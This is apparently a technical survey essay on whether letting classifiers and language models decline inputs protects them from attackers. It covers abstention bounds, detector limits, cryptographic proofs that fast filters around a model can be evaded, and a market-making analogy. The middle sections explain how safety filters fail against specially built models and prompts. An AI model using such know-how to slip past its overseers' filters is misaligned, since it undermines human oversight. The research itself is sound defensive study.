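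It also declines few honest inputs. Among the first *n* honest inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off could have landed in the gap if it had arrived last. Every order of arrival is equally likely, so the *n*th honest input lands in the gap with probability at most 2/*n*. Adding this up over *T* rounds gives about 2 log *T* declined honest inputs, or roughly 28 in a million rounds. The adversary's inputs only narrow the gap, because they come with correct labels.

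For richer classes of rules, a program that waited for certainty would decline almost everything. If the true rule may give label 1 on two separate intervals, for example, the second could be tiny and lie anywhere the program has not yet seen a label.

Goel and colleagues' general algorithm risks a wrong prediction only when the mistake would remove much of the remaining doubt. It measures this doubt as the probability that the classifiers that fit all the labels so far could assign every possible pattern of labels to a few fresh honest inputs. For each new input, it calculates how much doubt would remain if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If much would remain either way, it declines. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more doubt, so a mistake removes at least 40% of the doubt. For a class of VC dimension *d*, their theorem gives at most *d*² log *T* mistakes and 6*d* declined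 honest inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Heinzler later corrected some inaccuracies in their proofs.

In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues improved on both numbers in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. The earlier algorithm works through *d* separate measures of doubt one after another, while theirs combines them into a single score. That score starts at no more than (1 + *β*)^*d*, never falls below 1 and drops by at least a quarter with every mistake, so the program can make at most *d* × log(1 + *β*) / log(4/3) mistakes. It declines at most 2*T*/*β* honest inputs on average, so the developer can choose *β* to trade one kind of error for the other.

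With *β* = *T*, a class of VC dimension 10 and a million rounds, this comes to at most 480 mistakes and an average of 2 declined honest inputs, compared with about 1,400 and 60 under the bounds from 2023. This guarantee is very strong, given that the adversary may control nearly all the inputs and adapt to everything the program does.

### When the program does not know what honest inputs look like

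Both results assume that the program knows the exact distribution of honest inputs. A real system could try to estimate it from past traffic, but that traffic also includes the adversary's inputs. Blanchard and colleagues describe how this can distort a simple estimate of the remaining doubt. If the adversary inserts enough copies of one input, the estimate falls towards zero while the true doubt stays the same.

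Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that when a program does not know the honest distribution, its expected total of mistakes and wrongly declined inputs must grow at least in proportion to √*T*, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

In the proof, the adversary hides the honest inputs among lookalikes. For a million rounds, it prepares about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs, all built to the same pattern. One block, picked at random, contains the honest inputs, and the adversary inserts the rest. Whenever the program declines, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning away an honest input. Whenever it answers, it has a similar chance of being wrong until the block's single informative input appears, and in many blocks that input never appears. Whatever the program does, the expected total of wrong answers and honest inputs turned away over a million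 rounds is on the order of 1,000.

The next problem was to find algorithms that come close to this limit. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first one that works for every class of finite VC dimension. Edelman and Goel had a better rate for one class, in which a straight line divides points in a plane. Blanchard and colleagues then reached the limit for every class of finite VC dimension. The last column compares the bounds over a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of *d*.

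| Result without knowledge of the honest distribution | Mistakes plus declined honest inputs | For *T* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Blanchard, every class | *T*^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Edelman and Goel, straight lines in a plane | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, every class | √(*dT*) | 1,000 |
| Edelman and Goel, limit that no algorithm can beat | √*T* | 1,000 |

A developer who cares more about mistakes than about refusals can reduce the mistakes from about 1,000 to about 32, but this raises the number of declined honest inputs from about 1,000 to about 32,000. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor for every class.

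The two results for every class require the adversary to fix all its inputs before the first round, which is a serious limitation. Attackers in practice watch the responses and adjust, which makes them harder to handle. Yu and Blanchard asked whether any algorithm could keep both kinds of error low against such an attacker for every class of finite VC dimension. The November paper does so only for classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers, which separate two groups of points with a line, a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions. Its bound for linear classifiers in *p* dimensions includes the term *p*⁵ × (log *T*)⁵. In two dimensions and over a million rounds, that term alone is about 16 million if the constant in front of it is 1. A bound larger than the number of rounds is uninformative, so this guarantee is only meaningful for much longer streams.

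All of these results also assume correct labels. Heinzler took a first step towards handling noisy labels, for a single cut-off on a line and a known distribution of honest inputs. Each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, so the program can't rely on any single label. Instead, it collects a group of labels from the middle of the gap, discards the cut-offs that fit them clearly worse than the best one, and repeats this on the narrower gap.

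The expected number of departures from the true rule is at most 1, and the number of declined honest inputs grows with the square of log *T*. Heinzler considers this not much worse than the result without noise, which is fair as far as growth is concerned, but the constants are large. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the bound for a million rounds allows about 28,000 declined honest inputs, compared with 28 when every label is right. With 40% wrong, it allows about 230,000. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice.

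### What the theorems need and a language model lacks

Some systems fit these assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer processor, which often predicts which way a program will branch and starts work before the branch is decided. The processor can decline to predict by waiting, and the correct branch soon becomes available either way. A wrong prediction wastes work, while waiting slows legitimate programs somewhat. Even here, someone has to show that the true rule belongs to a manageable class.

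The theorems are consistent with the experiments in which attackers got past language models that were free to refuse. Those models mostly evaluated each request in isolation, using what they learned from earlier examples, so they had no more of a guarantee than SelectiveNet did. To get one, a language model would need at least three things it lacks.

The first is a known class of rules that contains the right one and is small enough to learn. Rejectron needs on the order of *d*/*ε*² labelled examples, so keeping errors and declined honest inputs to 5% each takes about 400 examples for every unit of VC dimension, before the logarithmic factor. If a network with a billion parameters had a VC dimension of a billion, that would be 400 billion labelled examples, plus an equally large batch of test inputs. At every step, Rejectron also has to find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest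 errors, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for large networks. The algorithms that answer one input at a time have a similar problem. Edelman and Goel note that the obvious way to estimate the probabilities the 2023 algorithm uses would take a number of samples that grows as *T* to a power proportional to *d*.

Requests to language models also lack clear labels. The theorems are about yes-or-no questions with one correct answer, but whether a reply about chemistry is dangerous can depend on who is asking and what they already know, and careful reviewers will sometimes disagree. Under the floor of √(*η*/8), if the best available rule disagreed with the labels on 8% of requests (*η* = 0.08), no algorithm could guarantee that both the error rate and the share of honest requests declined were below 10%.

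The algorithms that process one input at a time also need to learn the correct label after each answer. Goel et al. and Blanchard et al. show that an algorithm does not need labels for the inputs it declines, but it still has to find out when an answer was wrong. An attacker who has obtained a forbidden answer has no reason to report it.

Finally, most of the theorems assume that honest inputs come from one distribution that never changes. But people's questions to a chatbot change with the news, the school year and the release of new products. When a new disease appears, thousands of honest users may start asking about it, and this cluster of new questions would look much like an attack to an algorithm like Rejectron. The program could decline all of these questions without breaking its guarantee, because the theorem defines honest inputs as those from the old distribution.

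## The view that declining safely is nearly as hard as answering safely

To decline at the right moments, a program has to recognise the inputs it would get wrong. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, for the most studied kind of attack on image classifiers, this is hardly easier than classifying the inputs correctly. Many researchers had thought it was easier, because a program might spot a bad input without knowing the right answer. Cryptographers have since proved limits on the filters that developers put around language models. On this view, letting a program decline mostly moves the difficulty from answering an input to judging whether to answer it.

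### From a system that may decline to one that must answer

Tramèr considers an attacker who takes a clean image and changes it by at most a distance *ε*, such as 8 out of 255 per pixel. A classifier that must answer is robust on an image if it correctly labels the clean version and every altered version within *ε*. The standard is easier for a classifier that may decline, which Tramèr calls a detector. It must label the clean version correctly, but it can either correctly label or decline each altered version.

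The theorem says that anyone who has a detector robust within *ε* can build a classifier that always answers and is robust within *ε*/2. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on the input. If the detector gives a label, return it.
2. If the detector declines, search the inputs within *ε*/2 for one that it does label, and return that label.
3. If there is no such input, return a label at random.

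Suppose *ε* is 8 and an attacker has moved a picture of a cat by 4. If the detector labels the altered picture, the label is right, because the picture is within 8 of the original. If the detector declines, the search covers everything within 4 of the altered picture, including the original. The detector labels the original correctly, so the search always has at least one picture to find.

It may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most 4 from the altered one, which is 4 from the original, so it is at most 8 from the original. Within that distance, the detector either declines or answers "cat". The detector did not decline this picture, so it answers "cat".

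The random guess in step 3 therefore matters only for images on which the detector was not robust. The new classifier fails on at most the same share of images as the detector, and it is at least as accurate on unaltered images.

Tramèr compares the result to a fact about error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect two flipped digits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer valid message.

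The search makes the new classifier impractical. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are 9^3,072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster methods exist, but none is sure to succeed when the detector is a neural network.

However, the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classifiers trained on attacked images can already resist every attack on their training images, but they do much worse on new images. If more computing power would not fix that, a very robust detector should surprise us about as much as a very robust classifier. Tramèr presents this last step as a judgement from experience.

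Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust within *ε*/2 into a detector robust within *ε* by declining whenever some input within *ε*/2 gets a different label. Suppose *ε* is 8, and an attacker changes the cat picture by 8 so that the classifier answers "dog". The picture halfway between the original and the altered one is 4 from each. The classifier still labels it "cat" because it is close enough to the original, so the detector declines the altered picture. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's rule of declining near the decision boundary, with a margin of half the attacker's range, and it likewise declines some clean images.

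If computing power is unlimited, a right to decline can therefore at most double the distance that a system withstands. Doubling is still useful because accuracy falls as the changes get larger. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison kept 79% accuracy against changes of up to 4 steps per pixel and 59% against changes of up to 10.

Doing the converse exactly also requires a search. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a quicker method that uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the scores change slowly, an image that an attacker has only just pushed across the boundary must still have two nearly tied scores, so the detector can decline near-ties without searching. The guarantee depends on how accurate the value used for that limit is.

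### Checking detectors against the theorem

Researchers already had reason to distrust detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them from seven papers. Against an attacker who did not know about the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed. Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An informed attacker got past it every time by changing the digits only about 10% more than the unaware attacker did.

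Tramèr's theorem can be used to identify doubtful claims about detectors without attacking them. A claim is doubtful if the detector's reported accuracy against changes of a given size is higher than any known classifier achieves against changes half that size. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results reported for 12 of them would imply a classifier far more robust than the best one known. For example, one team reported 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9, measured as the straight-line distance between images. The best known classifier achieved 30% at half that distance.

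Another team reported good results on handwritten digits against changes larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a 3 into an 8. None of the 12 teams had claimed a breakthrough in classification, and most of the 14 had tested only against fixed attacks.

Results for certified defences, whose accuracy is guaranteed by a proof, closely match the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps, and the best certified detector had 37% when each pixel could change by up to 8. When those limits were doubled, the figures were 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector.

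The check still applies to new work. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports that adding a detector raised one classifier's accuracy under an adaptive attack from 7% to 77%. If that result holds, someone with unlimited computing power could build a classifier that always answers and is right about 77% of the time at half the distance, minus some accuracy for clean images that the detector declines by mistake. That would be a large gain for a classifier that had almost no robustness, so the defense needs testing against stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

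### Filters that are faster than the model

Tramèr's theorem does not account for computing power, but a filter that reads every request to a chatbot has to use little of it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether a fast filter can always protect a language model.

The main result assumes that the filter's designers do not trust the model. They can send the model test prompts, but the finished filter cannot look inside it. The filter must also let through nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. The result relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of step-by-step work to solve, however many processors the solver has. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

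If they do exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Other versions of the theorem rule out more filters but give the attacker more help:

| What the filter reads | What the proof assumes | Filters that fail |
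|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | All that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts | The attacker shares a secret key with the model, and some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | All efficient ones |
| Prompts | The model has a public key that anyone can use, and public-key encryption is secure | All efficient ones |
| Answers | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter cannot measure harm directly | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model |

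"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The team also proves a similar limit for filters that may reword prompts as well as block them.

These results show what can happen with some model. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they built for the proofs behave in a contrived way. But they argue that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses become real ones, such as a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves used in 2016 to take more than $60 million. That is a fair reason for caution, but it does not show that any model in use has the weakness.

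The broader conclusion that external filters cannot make a model safe goes further than the theorems, which show only that no filter works for every possible model. A particular filter may still work for a particular model. The result matters most to someone filtering a model from a supplier they do not trust. A company that trained the model and can read its internal activity is in a better position.

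The theorem about answers also requires that harm be hard to recognise in the text, because otherwise, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, a filter can recognise it. They have in mind cases such as a long business plan that subtly leads a company to drop clients of a certain kind, where the harm appears only when someone carries out the plan. Their proof uses a specially constructed measure of harm.

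The main theorem does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. The team answers that a developer who had such a filter, and trusted it, could use it in place of the model. That doesn't seem to follow, because a system can be good at judging requests without being able to carry them out. But the theorem still implies that a filter may need about as much computing power as the model it guards.

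### When an input has many right answers

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that the difficulty of recognising a bad input depends on whether the task has one right answer, such as labelling an image of a cat, or many good ones, such as writing a poem. The paper compares two defences. In detection, the model's original answer stands unless a check flags the input as suspicious. In mitigation, a second procedure runs after the input arrives and may either replace the answer or flag the input.

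A classification task that allows detection also allows mitigation, and vice versa. A defender can turn detection into mitigation by repeating the model's answer and adding the detector's flag. Given a mitigation procedure instead, the defender can run it and flag the input if the new label differs from the model's. Only one label can be right, so if the new label is right and differs from the model's, the model was wrong.

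This comparison avoids two weaknesses of Tramèr's theorem, since it needs little extra computing and no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. But it proves less, because a defender using mitigation may still flag inputs and so doesn't have to answer all of them.

The comparison fails when a task has many right answers, because two good poems will also differ. Assuming that three advanced cryptographic tools exist, Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task, in which mitigation works but detection is impossible. A defender who trained on *K* examples can mitigate with roughly √*K* fresh ones, or about 1,000 after training on a million. Detection fails even with far more fresh examples, and the attacker needs only a small, fixed number.

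In this task, answering a bad input well is easier than recognising it. The defender succeeds because the attacker must commit to an input first, and the defender then uses examples the attacker has never seen. This partly reverses the usual order, in which the defender fixes a model and the attacker then studies it. The task is artificial, but Gluch and Goldwasser compare it to AI companies' growing use of computing power at answer time to make models safer.

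### Attackers who want the system to decline

Most of these results count a declined attack as a success for the defender. That is reasonable when a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, but less so when the attacker changes an input that someone else depends on. A sticker on a speed-limit sign may make a car's classifier decline to read the sign, and then a person has to take over. The first adversary to beat KataGo won in a similar way, by getting the program to pass.

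In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study a classifier with two labels and a fixed decision boundary, which declines any input in a chosen region. As in Laidlaw and Feizi's work, declining counts as an error on ordinary inputs but not on altered ones. Al Makdah et al. prove that enlarging the region always raises the error on ordinary inputs (the nominal error) and lowers the error on altered ones (the adversarial error), however the developer chooses the region. In one of their examples, the nominal error rises from 31% when the classifier never declines to 100% when it always declines, at which point the adversarial error is zero.

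The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Any ordinary input that the larger region adds either was already answered wrongly or now becomes an error, and any altered input it adds can no longer receive a wrong answer.

Adversarial error does not count declining an altered input as an error, so it can fall even as the classifier gives fewer correct answers. Suppose an attacker alters 100 road signs, and a classifier that never declines reads 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. After the developer lets it decline, it reads 30 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 60. The adversarial error has fallen from 30% to 10%, but the car now reads only 30 signs correctly instead of 70, which helps an attacker who only wants to stop the car.

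In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) measured this second drawback. They argue that the penalty for declining should depend on how much the attacker changed the input. A classifier should be able to read a sign with a speck of dirt on it, but declining may be the best response to a barely legible one.

Chen and colleagues' clearest case is CCAT, an existing detector for handwritten digits. It declined only 1.8% of clean images. By the usual measure, which counts declining an altered image as a success, its accuracy was 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. But an attacker could make it decline 99.3% of the test images with changes of no more than 0.02. When Chen and colleagues counted declining an image changed by that little as a failure, the detector's failure rate rose from 24.5% to 99.4%.

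Like Laidlaw and Feizi's method, theirs declines inputs near the decision boundary. On the same test, it failed 9.6% of the time by the usual measure and 9.7% by the stricter one. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, the better of its two versions failed 43% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps and 78% when the limit was 16, though it still beat the alternatives.

Chen and colleagues' theory also shows how the doubling that Tramèr found shrinks once forced refusals count. Suppose *ε* is the attacker's range and *r* is the distance within which declining counts as a failure. With two labels and the best choice of margin, a detector fails on no more images than its underlying classifier does at a distance of (*ε* + *r*)/2. When *ε* is 8, the classifier has to be robust within 4 if declining altered images carries no penalty (*r* = 0), within 6 if *r* is 4, and within 8 if *r*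 is 8, at which point being able to decline gives no advantage. Chen and colleagues also prove that no detector can beat this bound in the worst case.

### Whether the two views conflict

Learning theorists have proved that declining can defeat an attacker who sends anything at all, which sounds incompatible with a proof that it gains at most a factor of two. The theorems describe different situations:

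| Result | What the attacker may send | What the system sees before it answers | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | Clean inputs, changed by at most *ε* | One input | Unlimited |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Anything | A whole batch of inputs | Enough for searches that may be infeasible |
| Goel and colleagues | Anything | One input, plus the right labels of earlier ones | Often impractical |
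| Ball and colleagues, main theorem | Prompts made for a specially built model | One prompt | Much less than the model has |

Tramèr and the learning theorists also disagree about what counts as a right answer. Tramèr uses the label of the clean image the attacker started from, which makes sense only if *ε* is too small to change what the image shows. The learning theorists use the true label of the input the program receives, so an attacker who turns a 3 into a perfect 8 fails if the program answers "8".

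In Goel and colleagues' example of a hidden cut-off, a program that declines inside the gap where the cut-off might lie makes no mistakes, while a program that must answer keeps making them. The gain from being allowed to decline is therefore far larger than a factor of two.

Tramèr's search cannot turn the program that declines into one that always answers. Starting from a number in the gap, the search would find nearby numbers labeled 0 on one side and 1 on the other, and would provide no way to choose between the two labels. It works only when the input was made by slightly changing a clean input with the same label.

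The limits on filters do not contradict the guarantees either. Ball and colleagues' prompt filters fail because they lack the time to do what the model does, while Goldwasser and colleagues assume that their algorithm can complete its searches, however long they take. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) even uses Tramèr's theorem to support declining. It lets the defender both decline and see the whole batch, and proves that this combination needs less training data against small changes.

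The sceptics are right about detectors that judge one slightly altered image at a time, as most existing detectors do, but their case is weaker for chatbots. Tramèr's theorem holds for any consistent measure of distance, including the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. But adding the word "not" can reverse what a request means, so the theorem could cover only very small edits, and someone who writes a harmful request from scratch isn't altering a similar harmless one. For language models, the sceptics have to rely on the theorems about filters, which use specially built models, and on the record of defences that attackers have broken.

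All these results also require the system to answer honest inputs. Relaxing that requirement makes declining safely easier, and removing it makes declining safely trivial. A chatbot that refuses every question about viruses does not have to work out which are dangerous, but it cannot help a student revising for a biology exam.

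## The view that the obligation is worth its losses: binding quotes in financial markets

A defender can also answer almost everyone, accept some losses and charge all customers a little more to cover those losses. Stock dealers have worked like this for decades. Exchanges record the dealers' trades, so economists can estimate what the practice costs and what customers get in return.

### A firm quote is a free option

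A *market maker* is a dealer that stands ready to both buy and sell a share. Its *bid* is the price at which it buys, and its *ask* is the higher price at which it sells. Someone who wants to sell 500 shares can do so without waiting for a buyer. A dealer that bids $19.75 and asks $20 earns a spread of 25 cents on each share it buys from one customer and sells to another.

A dealer bound by its quotes can lose money when news arrives. *The Effects of SOES on the Nasdaq Market* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of a dealer who leaves those two prices unchanged while its competitors move to $20.25 and $20.50. The dealer's quotes are now *stale*, so anyone who notices can buy from it at $20 and sell to a competitor at $20.25, for a profit of $250 on 1,000 shares.

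Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid-Ask Spread*, analysed firm quotes as options. An option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to trade at a fixed price, and investors normally pay for one. A firm ask is an option to buy from the dealer, and a firm bid is an option to sell to the dealer. The dealer gives both to all traders for free, and a well-informed trader will use them only when the price is wrong. Options are worth more when prices move a lot, so the theory predicts wider spreads for volatile shares. It also predicts narrower spreads for heavily traded shares.

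The dealer usually can't tell a well-informed trader from someone who is selling shares to pay for a new roof. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) explain in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* that the dealer has to recover from the second kind of customer what it loses to the first. They show that this alone creates a spread, even if the dealer has no other costs and competition has reduced its profit to zero.

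A simplified calculation gives the size of the charge. Let *π* be the share of orders from traders who know that the price is about to move by *J* dollars, and let *s* be half the spread. The dealer loses *J* − *s* per share to the informed traders and earns *s* per share from everyone else. It breaks even when *π*(*J* − *s*) = (1 − *π*)*s*, or *s* = *πJ*. If 5% of orders come from traders who know about a coming move of $1, every ordinary customer pays 5 cents a share to cover the dealer's losses. If half of orders do, the charge is 50 cents, and many ordinary customers would probably stop trading.

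### What the rules require

In the United States, the obligation comes from Rule 602, which appears in the online code of federal regulations as eCFR's *Dissemination of quotations in NMS securities*. A dealer must accept any order from another dealer, or from the kinds of customer it usually serves, at its published price or better and up to its published quantity. The rule leaves out odd lots, which are orders smaller than the standard trading unit. It also releases the dealer in four situations:

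- The dealer sent the exchange a new price before the order arrived.
- The dealer was in the middle of another trade in the same share and changes its price immediately afterwards. It must then honour the new price.
- The exchange announces that heavy trading or unusual conditions prevent it from publishing accurate quotes.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, grants an exemption.

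This obligation is narrower than it sounds. The dealer picks its own price, can limit the quantity, and can change its price after one bad trade before it has to accept the next. Rule 602 also doesn't require a dealer to quote for any minimum share of the day.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2016) sets a minimum obligation for firms that use algorithms to make markets. As adopted, it requires a firm that regularly acts as a market maker to sign an agreement with the exchange. The firm must then post binding buy and sell quotes for at least half of each day's continuous trading hours. Neither quote may be much larger than the other, and the spread may not exceed the exchange's maximum.

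A firm may stop quoting altogether only in the exceptional circumstances that the regulation lists. These include war, strikes, civil unrest, cyber sabotage, and volatility extreme enough to trigger safeguards for most of the shares in a trading segment. They also include disorderly trading and certain problems at the firm itself, such as a broken data feed or a lack of capital. Scheduled news, such as a company's results, does not count, but a firm that has to quote for only half the day could still choose to be absent when the results come out.

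Both sets of rules therefore limit the obligation to respond. American dealers can limit their exposure to any one price, and European firms can also limit their hours. Nasdaq imposed a much stricter obligation for several years.

### How Nasdaq made answering compulsory

Nasdaq began in 1971 as a network of dealers who posted prices on screens and did much of their trading by telephone. By the early 1980s small orders had become a burden, so NASD, the dealers' association that ran the market, built the Small Order Execution System (SOES). The SEC approved it in 1985, and dealers joined voluntarily. A broker could send an order of up to 500 shares, and the system automatically carried it out at the best price any dealer was showing.

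Many dealers left Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System (SOES) during the crash of October 1987, when the Nasdaq index fell by 27% in a month. Brokers then had to telephone the dealers, the lines were overloaded, and many small investors could not trade. In June 1988 the SEC approved new rules that made SOES compulsory for every dealer in Nasdaq's larger stocks. A dealer who stopped making a market in a stock without an accepted excuse could not resume for 20 business days. For the most active stocks, the maximum order rose to 1,000 shares, and each dealer had to accept at least five orders of that size.

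According to GAO, regulators and public commenters did not foresee who would use the system. A few firms soon noticed that their customers could trade with a dealer before it could react to news. They supplied day traders with software that flagged any dealer whose prices were out of line, and the traders could then send several orders with one keystroke. Dealers called these traders "SOES bandits". By September 1995 day traders accounted for about 83% of the shares traded on SOES, although SOES generally handled less than 10% of Nasdaq's volume.

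The day traders had the same freedoms as someone attacking an AI system. They chose the stock and the moment and could ignore any price that was accurate, while a dealer had to keep its prices current in every stock it covered. *The trading profits of SOES bandits* (Harris and Schultz, 1998) reports that the day traders made only a small average profit per trade but traded dozens or hundreds of times a week, usually before most dealers had updated their prices. They did not need secret information to make money, and they knew less than the dealers. Harris and Schultz point out that a day trader keeps all the profits and bears all the losses, so has more reason to pay attention than a dealing firm's employee.

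NASD first tried to keep the day traders out of SOES. In 1988 it barred brokers from splitting large orders into small ones, and then from entering orders for "professional trading accounts", which included any account with five or more day trades through SOES in a day. It expanded the definition in 1991. William Timpinaro, a day trader, and others challenged the new definition in court. In 1993 the judges found it too vague, and NASD withdrew the ban. The day traders sent the same kind of order as the people SOES was meant to serve, so NASD had to identify them by patterns across many orders.

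NASD also reduced the obligation itself. From October 1991, dealers had 15 seconds after a trade to update their price before accepting another similar order. Later changes reduced the number of shares at risk. For the most active stocks, the minimum changed as follows:

| From | Largest SOES order | Shares that a dealer had to be ready to trade |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| January 1994 | 500 | 1,000 |
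| March 1995 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| January 1997 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| July 1998 | 1,000 | 100 |

The 1998 figure is the smallest quantity a dealer could display. Nasdaq had tested it on a sample of stocks since January 1997. FINRA's *SEC Approves New Small Order Execution System Rules*, a notice to dealers about the 1994 changes, explains that lower limits would give them a better chance to react to market movements.

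NASD also twice proposed letting dealers decline orders. N\*Prove would have given them 15 seconds to do so, and its successor, NAqcess, would have given them 20 seconds but allowed refusals only while they were updating their price after a trade. The SEC approved neither. It worried that orders would queue under N\*Prove and that NASD would not enforce the firm-quote rule properly. The SEC's investigation later found that dealers had been failing to honour their published prices, which is a good reason to be wary of giving them a wider right to refuse.

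### Did the day traders make dealers worse or better?

Dealers argued that customers paid for the day traders' profits. Each dealer could watch only so many stocks, so some of its prices were bound to go stale, and it widened its spreads to cover the losses. Dealers also reported making markets in fewer stocks and complained that day traders bought ahead of large investors. In GAO's example, a broker sets out to buy 10,000 shares from ten dealers who are offering 1,000 each. After it buys from two of them, day traders take the other 8,000 shares through SOES and sell them to the broker at a higher price.

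Day-trading firms replied that the threat of losing money on stale prices kept dealers alert. It gave dealers a reason to watch the market and update their quotes sooner, so that everyone else traded at more accurate prices. The dealers' response gives this argument some support. They automated the monitoring of their quotes, and opportunities to exploit stale prices became less frequent.

Foucault, Röell and Sandås (1999), in *Imperfect Market-Monitoring and SOES Trading*, built a model in which either side can be right. It works in three stages:

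1. Dealers post their spreads.
2. Dealers and day traders decide how closely to watch the news. Closer attention takes more effort, and a person's chance of reacting first equals their share of everyone's total attention.
3. News may arrive. If a day trader reacts first, the dealers showing the best price share the loss. If a dealer reacts first, it changes its own price, and this alerts both the other dealers and the day traders, who then race to act.

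Suppose that attention is equally costly for everyone and that when one dealer changes its price, the other dealers always react before any day trader. The dealers' combined attention then equals that of a single day trader, however many dealers there are, because each dealer bears only part of the loss and so watches less. With *N* day traders, one of them reacts before any dealer to *N*/(*N* + 1) of all news, which is half with one day trader and 90% with nine.

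Suppose there are ten dealers, and news comes in 10% of trading rounds and moves the share's value up or down by 50 cents. In each of the remaining rounds, an ordinary customer places a maximum-size order. The model's formula gives a break-even spread of 5.4 cents with one day trader and 9.1 cents with nine, which so far supports the dealers.

But in the model, dealers also have a reason not to undercut one another, which can keep spreads above the break-even level. When a dealer offers the same price as its competitors, their price changes alert it to news. If it offers a better price, the others no longer have anything at stake, so they stop watching for news and it has to do all the watching itself.

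Automatic execution weakens this effect. When dealers cannot decline trades, a competitor's price change may alert a day trader who acts before they do. This makes it more dangerous to share a price with other dealers and more attractive to undercut them. In the example with one day trader, the spread can settle anywhere between 5.4 and 6.6 cents if dealers always act first. If the day trader acts first 30% of the time, the range is 6.3 to 6.5 cents. The obligation raises the lowest possible spread and slightly reduces the highest, so its effect on customers depends on how competitive the dealers were to begin with.

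The same model supports part of the argument about discipline. Each dealer watches the news more closely when it cannot decline a trade, whether the market settles at the top or the bottom of the range, but day traders watch the news less because they can follow the dealers' price changes instead. At the break-even spread, the drop in day traders' attention is larger, so total attention falls and prices adjust to news more slowly.

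### What happened to spreads

The cut from 1,000 to 500 shares in January 1994 offered a test of the dealers' case. Harris and Schultz (1997), in *The importance of firm quotes and rapid executions*, studied the 20 largest Nasdaq stocks before and after the change. SOES trades predicted short-term price movements, as one would expect if day traders were exploiting stale prices. Trading on SOES fell sharply after the cut, but there was no change in dealers' quoted spreads or in effective spreads, which reflect actual trade prices.

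If losses to day traders had been the main reason for wide spreads, spreads should have narrowed when day traders began trading much less. But dealers' pricing practices also kept spreads wide. In 1996 the SEC found that Nasdaq dealers had followed a pricing convention that often increased customers' costs, and the Department of Justice sued them for suppressing competition. The dealers settled without admitting guilt. Dealers who were avoiding competition might have kept the savings from the 1994 change, so the result does not prove that day traders cost other customers nothing.

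Foucault and colleagues instead compared different stocks, using December 1996 data on the 50 most actively traded Nasdaq stocks with a 1,000-share limit and 50 randomly chosen stocks with a 500-share limit. They measured day trading by the proportion of trades that were SOES orders of the maximum size. A simple correlation would have been misleading because day traders prefer stocks with narrow spreads, which make it cheap to exit a position. The researchers therefore estimated two equations together, one for how day trading affects spreads and one for how spreads affect day trading.

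They found no evidence that heavier day trading widened spreads. Depending on the sample, the effect was indistinguishable from zero or negative, which contradicted their model. The model was better at predicting which stocks day traders would favor, since they were more active in volatile stocks, stocks with narrow spreads and stocks with the larger order limit. The published version, *Market Making with Costly Monitoring* (Foucault, Röell and Sandås, 2003), is worded more cautiously and reports "less support" for the idea that day trading widens spreads.

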